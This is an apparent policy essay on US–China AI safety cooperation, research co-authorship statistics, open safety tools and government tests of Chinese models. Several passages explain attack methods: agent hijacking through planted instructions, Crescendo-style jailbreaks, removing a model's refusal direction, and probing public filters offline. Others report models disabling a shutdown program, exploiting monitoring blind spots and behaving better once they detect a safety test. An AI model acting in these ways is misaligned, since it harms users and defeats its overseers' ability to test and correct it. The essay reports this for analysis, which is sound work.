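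American secrecy probably wouldn't do much to stop any of this. Chinese companies already censor their models with published methods, and their government can ban foreign models. New research could still make censorship more precise. Ball and Hackemann point out that a more accurate filter for harmful content is also a more accurate filter for dissent. They still want alignment research to continue, because unaligned models would do serious harm, and they call for standard tests of what information a model suppresses. A censor would have less use for the methods that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour, which don't give the operator fine control over what a model does.

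### RAND's advice and the reply to it

Because of dangers like these, RAND thought it safer for the United States to talk with China about how to manage AI than to cooperate on technical work. It suggested discussing the risk management frameworks that both countries have, and "red lines", meaning levels of capability or dangerous behaviour that call for more concern. Officials could also compare their experience of incident reporting and running a safety institute. RAND admitted that even these talks might encourage China to take more risks, but they would generally not involve the most sensitive technical details. It also saw value in the contact itself, partly because earlier talks between experts had helped the United States share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

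RAND agrees with Bucknall and colleagues about protocols but not about verification. RAND's general rule would exclude verification because it is technical, although Bucknall and colleagues rate it as adding almost nothing to capabilities. Separating technical topics from non-technical ones is easy for an official to do, but it puts a method for counting chips in the same category as a method for improving a model's reasoning.

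One reply to RAND is that much of the technical work is already public. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* argues that American and Chinese experts already share a general understanding of AI's harmful uses and of reasonable countermeasures, including alignment techniques. RAND's first example, learning from human feedback, supports this. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of the method in 2017, and DeepSeek used such training for R1. DeepSeek also published a variant of the training algorithm, which Ball and Hackemann now list among the standard options. American officials would therefore protect nothing by refusing to discuss the method with China.

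The reply is much weaker for unpublished work, such as new elicitation techniques, which companies have commercial reasons to keep to themselves. IAPS, an American think tank, has warned that expert dialogues could spread information about building systems with dual-use capabilities. RAND's caution makes most sense for unpublished techniques and least for published methods that are easy to look up.

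Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment would go further than RAND, even on sensitive subjects. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he writes that one of the most valuable things the two countries could share is how they test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. He calls such discussions "delicate but doable", and would have the countries discuss broader approaches to testing if the details seemed too risky to share. He also thinks future safety breakthroughs may come from China, in which case Americans would benefit from a habit of exchange.

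Sheehan proposes comparing how much each technique would improve safety with how much it would improve capability. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Helping a rival control its AI breaks even when the expected harm it prevents equals the expected harm it adds by making the rival's dominance more likely. Suppose "25% safer" means a quarter less chance of catastrophe. If that chance was 10% and a catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm, the technique prevents 2.5 units of expected harm. If Chinese dominance counts as 40 units, sharing would be a mistake only if it raised the chance of dominance by more than 6.25 percentage points. A 2% gain in capability seems very unlikely to do that.

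It can be hard to measure how much a piece of research improves safety and how much it improves capabilities. A developer can test a filter that blocks requests about pathogens by running the same model with and without it and comparing the scores. But a discovery about how models represent ideas internally may lead to a capability gain only years later, through someone else's design, and nobody can measure that gain before deciding whether to share the discovery.

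## Measured research flows between the United States and China

American and Chinese researchers already write AI safety papers together, and counting those papers measures part of the exchange that governments are arguing about. China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and it still ranked first in 2022, the last year in Bucknall and colleagues' data. However, most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

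China can stay first in this ranking while joint work shrinks, as long as every other country stays behind it. The ranking also depends on how the researchers counted joint papers and what they counted as safety research.

### Counting a joint paper

The data come from the Country Activity Tracker (CAT) of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that collects statistics on research. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data for those years were incomplete.

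They count a paper once for each foreign country that has an author on it. Suppose American researchers publish ten safety papers in a year:

| Papers | Authors' countries | Added to China's count | Added to the UK's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | US only | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | US and China | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | US, China and UK | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | Total | 3 | 1 |

Three papers have a foreign co-author, but the two countries' counts add up to four because the last paper is counted for both. China's share is 30% of all American papers, or 75% of foreign co-authorships. The counts aren't weighted by each author's contribution, so a paper with nine American authors and one Chinese author counts the same as one with five of each.

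An author's country here means where they work, so a Chinese citizen at Berkeley counts as American. If she moves to Tsinghua University in Beijing and keeps writing with her old colleagues, their new papers count as joint US–China papers, even though the same people are exchanging the same ideas. Sources also classify companies differently. Concordia AI lists Microsoft Research Asia among the main Chinese safety groups, while ETO lists Microsoft as American.

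### What counts as a safety paper

ETO's *How we define AI safety* counts a paper as safety research if it focuses on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. Staff labelled a sample of papers by hand. ETO then wrote rules for recognising safety papers, many based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time. It used these rules to label papers for training a classifier, which sorted all the English-language AI articles in ETO's collection.

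ETO deliberately made this definition broad. It covers alignment, bias, methods for explaining a model's decisions, and robustness, which means working properly when inputs are unusual or hostile. It leaves out most research on protecting private data during training. Papers that present better benchmark scores as their main achievement are also less likely to qualify. The count may therefore miss some of the research that most improves AI capabilities as a side effect, which is the kind that would worry an American official most.

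Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) uses a much narrower definition. It includes papers and preprints with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, but only if they study large models or AI models for scientific research. It leaves out military AI and the security of a model's data and parameters. The two definitions would treat some typical papers like this:

| Subject of the paper | ETO | Concordia AI |
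|---|---|---|
| Helping a car's camera read road signs in fog | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Removing bias from a small credit-scoring model | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Stopping users from tricking a chatbot into harmful answers | Counts | Counts |
| Testing a large model for power-seeking | Counts | Counts |
| Training a model without exposing private data | Mostly doesn't count | Doesn't count |

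### How much China publishes

ETO's *AI safety* has the newest broad count, which covers 2019 to 2024. It is part of a collection of statistics that ETO updated in August 2026.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Share of world total | 21% | 12% |
| Growth over the period | 66% | 365% |
| Average citations per paper | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Papers among the most cited | 1,643 | 916 |

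Chinese output moved much closer to the American level over the six years, which the totals don't show. If output grew at a steady rate in both countries, Chinese researchers published about three safety papers for every ten American ones in 2019, and between eight and nine for every ten in 2024, or roughly 2,100 papers against 2,500.

The average American paper has more citations, but this is an imperfect guide to quality because Chinese papers are newer on average and researchers have had less time to cite them. ETO corrects for this by defining the most-cited papers as the top tenth of each publication year. By this measure the two countries are almost level, with about 14% of each country's papers in the top group. Tsinghua has more papers in that group than any other organisation, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon University's 126. Counting all safety papers, not just the most-cited, Tencent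 published 162, Alibaba 125 and Meta 124.

ETO's successive releases aren't a reliable measure of change over time. *Still a drop in the bucket* gave the United States 30% of about 45,000 safety papers from 2018 to 2023, or some 13,500 papers. The newer release has fewer American papers, even though it drops an early year and adds a later one in a growing field. ETO must have changed its data or methods, so the fall from 30% to 21% isn't good evidence of an American decline. The American share of the most-cited papers fell even more, from 58% in *The state of global AI safety research* to 44% and then 30%, but that isn't good evidence of a decline either.

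Safety was long a smaller part of AI research in China than in the United States. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported an ETO finding that 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, compared with 1% of Chinese ones. ETO counts only papers with English titles and abstracts, so it misses work published only in Chinese.

Concordia AI's narrower count has also risen quickly. The first two figures below are from its 2024 report. The other two are from its July 2026 report, as cited in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

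| Period | Chinese frontier safety papers per month |
|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 on average |
| The next six months | Nearly 15 on average |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

A ninefold rise in three years is too large to attribute to one unusually busy month, though Concordia AI may have adjusted its selection rules since 2024. Part of the rise probably reflects the growth of research on large models in general.

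The choice of definition affects the count more than any of these changes. In early 2024, Chinese researchers were publishing nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month, or about 180 a year. The broad definition gives about 12 times as many for that year. Someone could use the narrow count to argue that China neglects AI safety, or the broad one to argue the opposite.

### Who does the work, and on what

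In 2024 Concordia AI named 11 key research groups, most of them at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. To qualify, a group needed a researcher listed among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the project, on at least three frontier safety papers. The 2026 report names 28 groups, 20 of them at universities. If the threshold stayed at three papers, some of this increase comes from the growth in papers, which lets more groups qualify. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, co-wrote about one paper in ten.

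Alignment was the most common topic in the 2024 dataset. Interpretability research was rare, partly because Chinese researchers mostly did it on smaller models, and Concordia AI doesn't count research on those.

Even the narrow count includes much research that has little to do with extreme risks, such as papers on watermarking text or detecting deepfakes. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark tests models for ordinary harmful answers and for Chinese values such as harmony, which brings it close to content moderation. Concordia AI found in 2024 that industry associations' safety committees also worked mainly on content and data security.

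Other Chinese papers directly address the dangers Western safety researchers fear most. Shanghai AI Laboratory also built SALAD-Bench, which has questions about biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure. A group at Tianjin University tested models for power-seeking and for cooperation with other AI systems. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, researchers have more recently looked for ways to make protein-designing models safer and measured whether AI agents can copy themselves. Issue #24 describes more realistic tests of whether models can help with hacking.

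Research on loss of control is the most relevant to sharing, but Concordia AI's monthly totals combine it with other safety research, so a rise from 36 papers to 57 doesn't measure how many more Chinese researchers are studying it. The totals do mean that American researchers would have Chinese safety research to read. The assumption that sharing mostly benefits one side becomes weaker as China produces more good safety research.

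### Whether joint work is growing

The best recent figures are for AI research in general. Will Knight of WIRED used OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding tool, to analyse the papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Ben's Bites' *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* reports his finding that 141 of 5,290 papers in 2025 involved collaboration between American and Chinese laboratories, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024.

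The number of joint papers rose by 5% while the conference grew by 18%, so their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. If joint work had kept pace, there would have been 158 such papers in 2025, 17 more than there were. A few errors by Codex in sorting authors' affiliations could account for much of that shortfall. Joint work at this conference looks roughly flat, and two years are too few to establish a trend. Safety research may differ, because researchers who think AI could kill everyone have a stronger motive to work with a rival.

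Joint output is flat while Chinese output is growing, so Americans are involved in a shrinking share of Chinese research. China presented more papers than the United States at NeurIPS in 2025, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the top contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

Joint papers by American and Chinese researchers make up 3% of NeurIPS papers. If the United States banned such papers, researchers in either country could still read the other 97%, so the ban would keep few published methods from China. However, it would cut off much of the working contact through which researchers pass on tacit know-how.

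### Influence without a joint paper

Citations could in principle show how much each country learns from the other. ETO's averages don't show this because they combine citations from every country. A Chinese paper with 100 citations may have influenced many American laboratories, or only other Chinese ones. Measuring the flow would require sorting the citing papers by country and adjusting for how much each country publishes, since a country that publishes more also cites more.

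Individual papers show research flowing in both directions. Microsoft Research Asia and a Chinese partner tried to improve Anthropic's constitutional AI technique by adding a library of safety guidelines. Researchers at Tsinghua and the Chinese company RealAI tested whether doctored images could fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V, which gave both American companies free information about their products' weaknesses. Knight's analysis found that Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, featured in 106 Chinese papers at NeurIPS.

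It can be hard to tell which way knowledge moved between the two countries. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, put a paper from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, on its list of the best safety papers of 2023. The paper was about making models forget unwanted knowledge. Concordia AI notes that ByteDance researchers based in the United States did the relevant safety work, so the listing is not clear evidence that Chinese research influenced Americans.

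Researchers who move take their experience with them, so migration may matter more than citations, but the evidence on it is weak. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that American companies and institutions rely heavily on Chinese talent. It describes recruiters at NeurIPS speaking English and Chinese for an employer with offices in both countries. This shows a shared job market for AI researchers, but not how many safety researchers move each way or whether more are now returning to China. ETO and Concordia AI count papers by affiliation and don't follow authors from one job to the next. Tracking authors this way would give a rough measure of migration, although it would miss people who join a company and stop publishing.

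### Possible causes

Joint work might stall partly because of the vetting it requires. American academics who want to work with Chinese colleagues typically have to check them against sanctions lists and consider whether the colleagues' institutions have military links. Even when the rules allow a project, the checks take time and may lead a researcher to choose a partner elsewhere.

In late March 2026 NeurIPS announced that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under American sanctions and trade restrictions. The Wire China says this caused turmoil among AI scientists. The announcement came too late to explain the 2025 figures, but it may have discouraged some Chinese researchers from choosing American partners or an American conference.

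Under Chinese rules, an overseas nonprofit that wants to fund safety research in China must register an office there or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project has to go through the partner's bank account. EconoTimes quotes Nick Corvino, who wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that China's independent safety researchers have "basically no money". An American laboratory looking for a Chinese partner will therefore usually end up with a university or a state-backed institute, the partners likely to concern American security officials most.

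Visa problems could reduce visits without reducing joint papers, since co-authors can work online. Export controls on chips may push the two countries towards different hardware and research questions, even though they don't prohibit joint papers.

Nobody can separate these causes with two years of conference totals. A better study would count joint papers before and after Washington put certain Chinese universities on a restricted list, and compare those universities with similar ones that were not listed. If joint work fell equally in both groups, the restrictions would be an unlikely cause, and a general reluctance to collaborate or a shortage of visas would be more plausible.

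### What publication counts miss

Companies do much of the most relevant safety work and don't have to publish it. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 models, and only nine of those models had results by launch. The companies may have tested many of the others privately, but American researchers can't learn from unpublished tests.

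Some exchange happens in conversation. According to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026), a delegation from Concordia AI briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in October 2026. Counts of papers and citations don't include the visit, but it gave information about China directly to people who build frontier models.

Reading a paper leaves even less of a record. A DeepSeek engineer who fixed a training run after reading about Google's accidental penalty would have no reason to write a paper about it, so Google would get no citation for what may be the most useful application of its research that year. Many citations of the same work could come from academics who list it as related research but never train a model. Finding out whether a developer uses a safety method requires other evidence, such as its code, its technical reports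 or the behaviour of its models.

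## Open safety tools and their use by Chinese developers

Much AI safety research is released as free software. An engineer at a Chinese company can download a testing framework or a filter and run it the same day without telling its developers. Yet tests of Chinese models have repeatedly found safety gaps that existing tools could narrow.

### What the tools do

To use Inspect, the British institute's evaluation framework, a tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a rule for scoring the result. In April 2026 CAISI, the American testing body, used Inspect to test the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks that included capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately flawed program and find a hidden piece of text. The framework gives the model a challenge, and the model sends back a command, which the framework runs before returning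 the output. This continues until the model submits an answer or reaches its limit, which CAISI set at a weighted count of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The scoring rule then checks the answer. DeepSeek could have run much the same test itself.

Filters protect a model while people are using it. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, is a language model trained to classify text. If someone asks a company's chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the company's software first passes the question to Llama Guard with a list of forbidden categories. Llama Guard returns "unsafe" and the category, and the software blocks the question. If a cleverly worded question gets through, the software checks the chatbot's answer in the same way before showing it. Whoever runs the filter can edit the list, so a censor can add its own categories.

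Petri, an automated auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses one AI model to investigate another. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an AI assistant discovering that its employer is falsifying safety records. An auditor model then plays the employer, the staff and the company's computer systems in a long conversation with the model under test, and can go back and try another approach if one fails. A judge model scores each transcript for behaviour such as deception, so the researcher only has to read the worst ones. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, so it did not have to write its own testing framework.

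TransformerLens, a free interpretability toolkit, lets researchers examine what happens inside an open-weight model. A researcher can give the model a hundred harmful requests and a hundred harmless ones, and record the numbers passing through one layer. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives a direction that often corresponds to refusing. The researcher then removes that direction while the model runs. If the model stops refusing, the direction was helping to cause the refusals. In 2024 researchers reported that this method, which both helps explain refusal and disables it, worked on 13 open chat models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

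### Why open code needs no agreement

An open-source licence gives everyone permission in advance, so the author doesn't choose the users and usually doesn't know who they are. To keep Inspect from DeepSeek, the British government would have to withdraw it from American testers too, and every existing copy would still work. Users can read the code, which makes a backdoor harder to hide than in closed software, though not impossible.

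Old copies of safety tools lose value. After its early experiments on attacks against AI agents, CAISI concluded that shared testing frameworks need continuous improvement because new attacks keep appearing. A developer that downloads a tool only once will fall behind one that follows the project and contributes to it.

The Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer* proposes that the two governments discuss content filters, limits on what an agent can execute and other protections outside the model. It would exclude any method that requires access to a model's inner workings, because such methods could reveal how a rival builds its models. That rule makes sense for a company's private methods, but it can't do much to restrict interpretability toolkits that are already public.

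ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit launched in Paris in February 2025 with backing from OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox, offers free software for detecting and reviewing harmful content. It later worked with OpenAI on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies text according to a written policy supplied by the user. A newsletter essay by axrlab (2026) cites ROOST as an example of the global benefits of open safety tools, but doubts that governments will cooperate for long, partly because countries are reluctant to share with those that won't share back. Chinese companies can use ROOST's software without contributing anything, so ROOST doesn't depend on such reciprocity.

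### Chinese tools abroad

Chinese researchers also publish safety tools, and some Western developers use them. Peking University's BeaverTails dataset, from 2023, contains more than 330,000 pairs of questions and answers labelled for 14 kinds of harm. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle built a filter called WildGuard and tested whether it could recognise harmful answers, partly by using BeaverTails and another Peking University dataset, SafeRLHF.

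In September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of filters similar to Llama Guard. It labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and one version checks an answer while the main model is still writing it. The controversial label is useful because companies disagree about what to block. A children's app can treat controversial text as unsafe, while a research tool can let it through. Qwen3Guard also has a category for politically sensitive topics, which foreign users would want to examine before adopting the filter. Public download counts are poor evidence of its use abroad because they don't show who runs the filter or why.

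Chinese test suites can also help American companies directly. *A Safety Report*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other models for vulnerability to text and image attacks. Most of the researchers work at Fudan University in Shanghai, with co-authors in Australia and the United States.

### What Chinese developers report

Several Chinese developers name foreign safety tools and tests in their technical reports.

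| Model | Public tool or test | Where it comes from | What the developer used it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | HarmBench | United States | Measuring refusal of harmful requests |
| DeepSeek-R1 | XSTest | Europe | Checking for refusal of harmless requests |
| Kimi K2 | Promptfoo | United States | Generating attacks automatically |
| GLM-4.5 | SafetyBench | China (Tsinghua) | Multiple-choice questions about safety |

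DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but gave its fullest account of the model's safety eight months later, in the supplement to a paper in Nature. The supplement also describes a filter for DeepSeek's service, which flags suspicious conversations by keyword and has another DeepSeek model review them. The design resembles that of Meta's Llama Guard, but DeepSeek built the filter from its own model, so a search for Meta's code would not have found it.

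Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes something closer to a direct case of a Chinese developer using an open Western tool. Moonshot used Promptfoo to produce harmful requests and then disguise them. One disguise was Crescendo, a technique Microsoft researchers published that starts with innocent questions and moves gradually towards the forbidden one. Moonshot didn't need Microsoft's permission or help to test its model against Crescendo.

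A model can also pick up some of another model's habits through training data, perhaps including its refusals, without its developer adopting any safety tool. The Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's admission that some of the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately add such answers in the last phase of that training.

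All the entries in the table are tests, which are evidence that a developer measured a danger but not that it fixed one. A developer that reports results for one model also may not report them for the next. Z.ai published SafetyBench scores for GLM-4.5 in 2025, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that Z.ai reported no results on safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to hijacking for the newer model.

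Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year, according to the 2026 edition of Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China*, as cited by Thorbecke (2026) in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. Wagner and Lindblad (2026) announced the edition on 14 July in *AI Safety in China*.

Concordia AI's finding is compatible with SemiAnalysis' much less encouraging one, that only 3.6% of 857 Chinese releases had published safety results, because Concordia AI counts developers and SemiAnalysis counts models. If each of the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis review had published results for one model, all nine would count as reporting, but the results would cover only about 1% of releases. SemiAnalysis also included releases from as far back as 2021, when developers had less reason to test for catastrophic misuse.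 According to China Economic Review, it found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. Excluding those and the 3.6% with published results leaves 13, which had some disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

Concordia AI's figure better indicates whether developers know how to run and report such tests. The SemiAnalysis figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use a particular Chinese model, because the model's developer has probably published nothing about its safety.

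### What tests of the models found

The US government published its first large comparison in September 2025 through NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Its 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, also covered capability.

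Its best-known safety finding is that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. The finding concerns agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise her email, and one message contains an instruction to send her password to a stranger. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. A company can't judge how risky the agent is from the ratio alone. If American agents obeyed the planted instructions 2% of the time, the DeepSeek agents would obey them 24% of the time, but if the American rate were 0.2%, the DeepSeek rate would be only 2.4%.

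The misuse figures that Foreign Affairs cited come from a separate test in the same evaluation, in which the user was the attacker. DeepSeek gave harmful answers to 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. A developer could fix either weakness without fixing the other.

By July 2026, Z.ai's results were more mixed. None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried ever succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than other open-weight models, but fewer than American closed models.

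CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 clearly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten long technical tasks that asked it to build working attacks without mentioning harm to anyone. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Z.ai seems to have trained GLM-5.2 to recognise requests that sound criminal, rather than dangerous work in general.

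Moonshot had a similar problem with Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting to develop attacks. In a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, but the testers had switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions of the American models have filters, while Kimi K3 apparently had either no filters or ones that didn't work. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack.

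Open-weight models almost never refused tasks in AISI's other hacking tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally did, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

Chinese testers have found many of the same weaknesses in AI models as Western laboratories. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models in July 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs of strategic deception in several. Import AI, an American newsletter, noted that the tests covered both Chinese and Western models and that the results resembled Western findings. Concordia AI reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, tested 15 Chinese coding models and found that most lacked safeguards against hacking.

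In October 2026 a Chinese safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones. But AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model could still turn off a shutdown program, exploit blind spots in monitoring and, in long tasks, obey deceptive instructions. This fits the trend in Concordia AI's own tests. Its monitoring platform, described in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, began by tracking models from 15 developers worldwide for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

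### The testers' interests

The American results come from a government that wants American AI to win. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and the agency refers to "adversary AI systems" in its public description of its work. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress paid to remove, and recommends building an American alternative.

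CAISI's methods guard against some of this bias. For its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and checked its setup by reproducing a score that DeepSeek reported. CAISI also published favourable findings on GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which didn't suit the political message.

CAISI downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own servers, without any filters the developer uses in its commercial service, but it tests the safeguards of American closed models on the public versions, with their filters on. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI acknowledges that testing through the developers' own services might give different results, especially for safeguards. Its method is right for estimating what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy, but it provides little evidence of whether Z.ai or DeepSeek uses filters in its own products.

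Chinese testers have interests too, as CAICT belongs to the ministry that promotes the industry. According to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, companies register for CAICT's assessments and then receive certificates, which gives developers of weak models good reason not to register. CAICT's tests have also been narrower than their titles suggest. Its benchmark once included topics such as power-seeking by models, but ChinAI found that the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination (false statements presented as fact).

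The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns about AI risk, grades companies on their safety practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the highest grades in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). DeepSeek failed, but so did the American company xAI and France's Mistral, and Z.ai was more transparent than its Chinese peers. A developer's country evidently explains only part of these differences.

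American and Chinese testers agree that many Chinese models will help with hacking. Because the two groups have opposite reasons to exaggerate, their agreement is better evidence than either country's results alone.

### Why available tools go unused

Filters may be missing because they use computing power on every request, and Chinese companies have limited access to the best chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) lists safety evaluation among the uses that suffer from the chip shortage.

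Cost is a weak explanation for missing tests. AISI estimates that one full attempt at its simulated network attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Building such a test requires expensive experts, but free tools remove part of that cost, and a company that can train a frontier model can afford the rest.

Chinese regulation has pushed developers towards a different kind of safety. Foreign Affairs argues that companies worked on stopping models from producing politically sensitive content because that was Beijing's priority. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that China's technical standards for generative AI now include political requirements. Developers meet these requirements with refusal training and filters, which they could also use against hacking. The focus on political content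 would explain why developers with the skill to build safeguards still leave gaps in them.

If it is right, a change in the rules should change the models, and several changes are under way. China's main AI standards committee listed safety guardrails and agent safety among its priorities for 2026, according to AI Safety in China. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities began building a national safety benchmark in July 2026, although data leaks and hallucinations were prominent among the risks it targeted. Companies may already be responding. In the autumn, Wagner and Lindblad reported curbs on Kimi's help with cyberattacks, a staged release of GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance.

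Customers don't seem to demand much safety. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses choose Chinese models for their cost, near-frontier performance and freedom to customise. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and NIST's evaluation that September. Many of those users may not have known about the weaknesses NIST found, which is an argument for publishing more test results.

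Some developers may lack staff with the experience to use a tool's results to improve a model, but that can't be true of all of them. Z.ai made GLM-5.2 fairly resistant to hijacking, which is hard to do, yet still let it build attacks on request.

The last explanation is that safeguards are less effective on open-weight models. A developer can't make people who download the model run a filter beside it, and it can't watch for suspicious use or ban them. It can train the model to refuse, but users can undo this, for example by removing the direction that causes refusals. Safeguards are still useful, because many people who misuse a model won't bother to remove them or won't know how, and safeguards against hijacking protect users who have no wish to remove them. But a company might reasonably conclude that safeguards a determined criminal can remove in an afternoon aren't worth much effort.

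China's 2025 AI safety framework warned that open models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Beijing nevertheless let developers release DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* infers from this that it considered the risk acceptable for those models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says stricter rules for some models may follow.

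The Kimi K3 test helps distinguish between these explanations. The two institutes published their results four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, so they presumably tested a hosted version, whose safeguards users could not remove. The model attempted the attacks anyway. Open weights therefore can't be the whole reason for the gap, and weak incentives and content-focused rules look more important. A stronger test would give the same hacking requests and political questions to each developer's commercial service and to its downloadable model. If the service blocked the political questions but helped with the hacking, a shortage of tools or skill would be an unlikely explanation.

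Another free safety tool from the United States would probably do less than a Chinese rule requiring developers to use the existing tools and publish the results. The tools still matter because they make such a rule easier to follow.

### What open tools give attackers

Publishing a filter gives attackers a copy to practise on. To test a company's private filter, an attacker has to send requests to the company, which may notice a hundred similar attempts and close the account. With a downloaded copy, the attacker can try many wordings without the company seeing them, then send only the one that worked.

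A company can limit the risk of attackers learning to beat a public filter by training the filter further on its own examples, or by adding a private filter behind it. If each filter misses 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. If an attacker learns to beat the public filter every time, 10% of harmful requests get through, the same as if the company had only the private filter. A small developer that would otherwise have no filter is better off with the public one.

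Public tests have a similar weakness, since a developer can train its model to pass them. This may partly explain why GLM-5.2 resisted every published hijacking attack but did worse against newly invented ones. Models can also recognise a test and behave better during it. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave Chinese models a version of an Anthropic test in which fictional events threaten a model's goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that several of the models recognised the test and changed their behaviour, and that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of this awareness.

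Testers can use the same software without sharing their test questions. CAISI already runs some tests on Inspect, which anyone can download, but keeps its hijacking and biology tests private. A Chinese institute could do the same with its own questions, and neither side would have to reveal what it was testing for.

Interpretability toolkits are harder to defend on these grounds, because the technique that explains a model's refusals can also remove them, and the toolkits have no separate part that could be kept private. But anyone who wants to remove a model's refusals can already find the method and the software online, so withdrawing the toolkits now would mainly hurt researchers who are trying to make refusals harder to remove.

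## Unpublished know-how

The people who build a safety tool know which settings cause trouble, how the tool fails and when to distrust its results. Others can get the tool for free without getting this experience, much of which is hard to write down. If Chinese developers lack it, the papers and tools they already have may be less useful to them than they appear.

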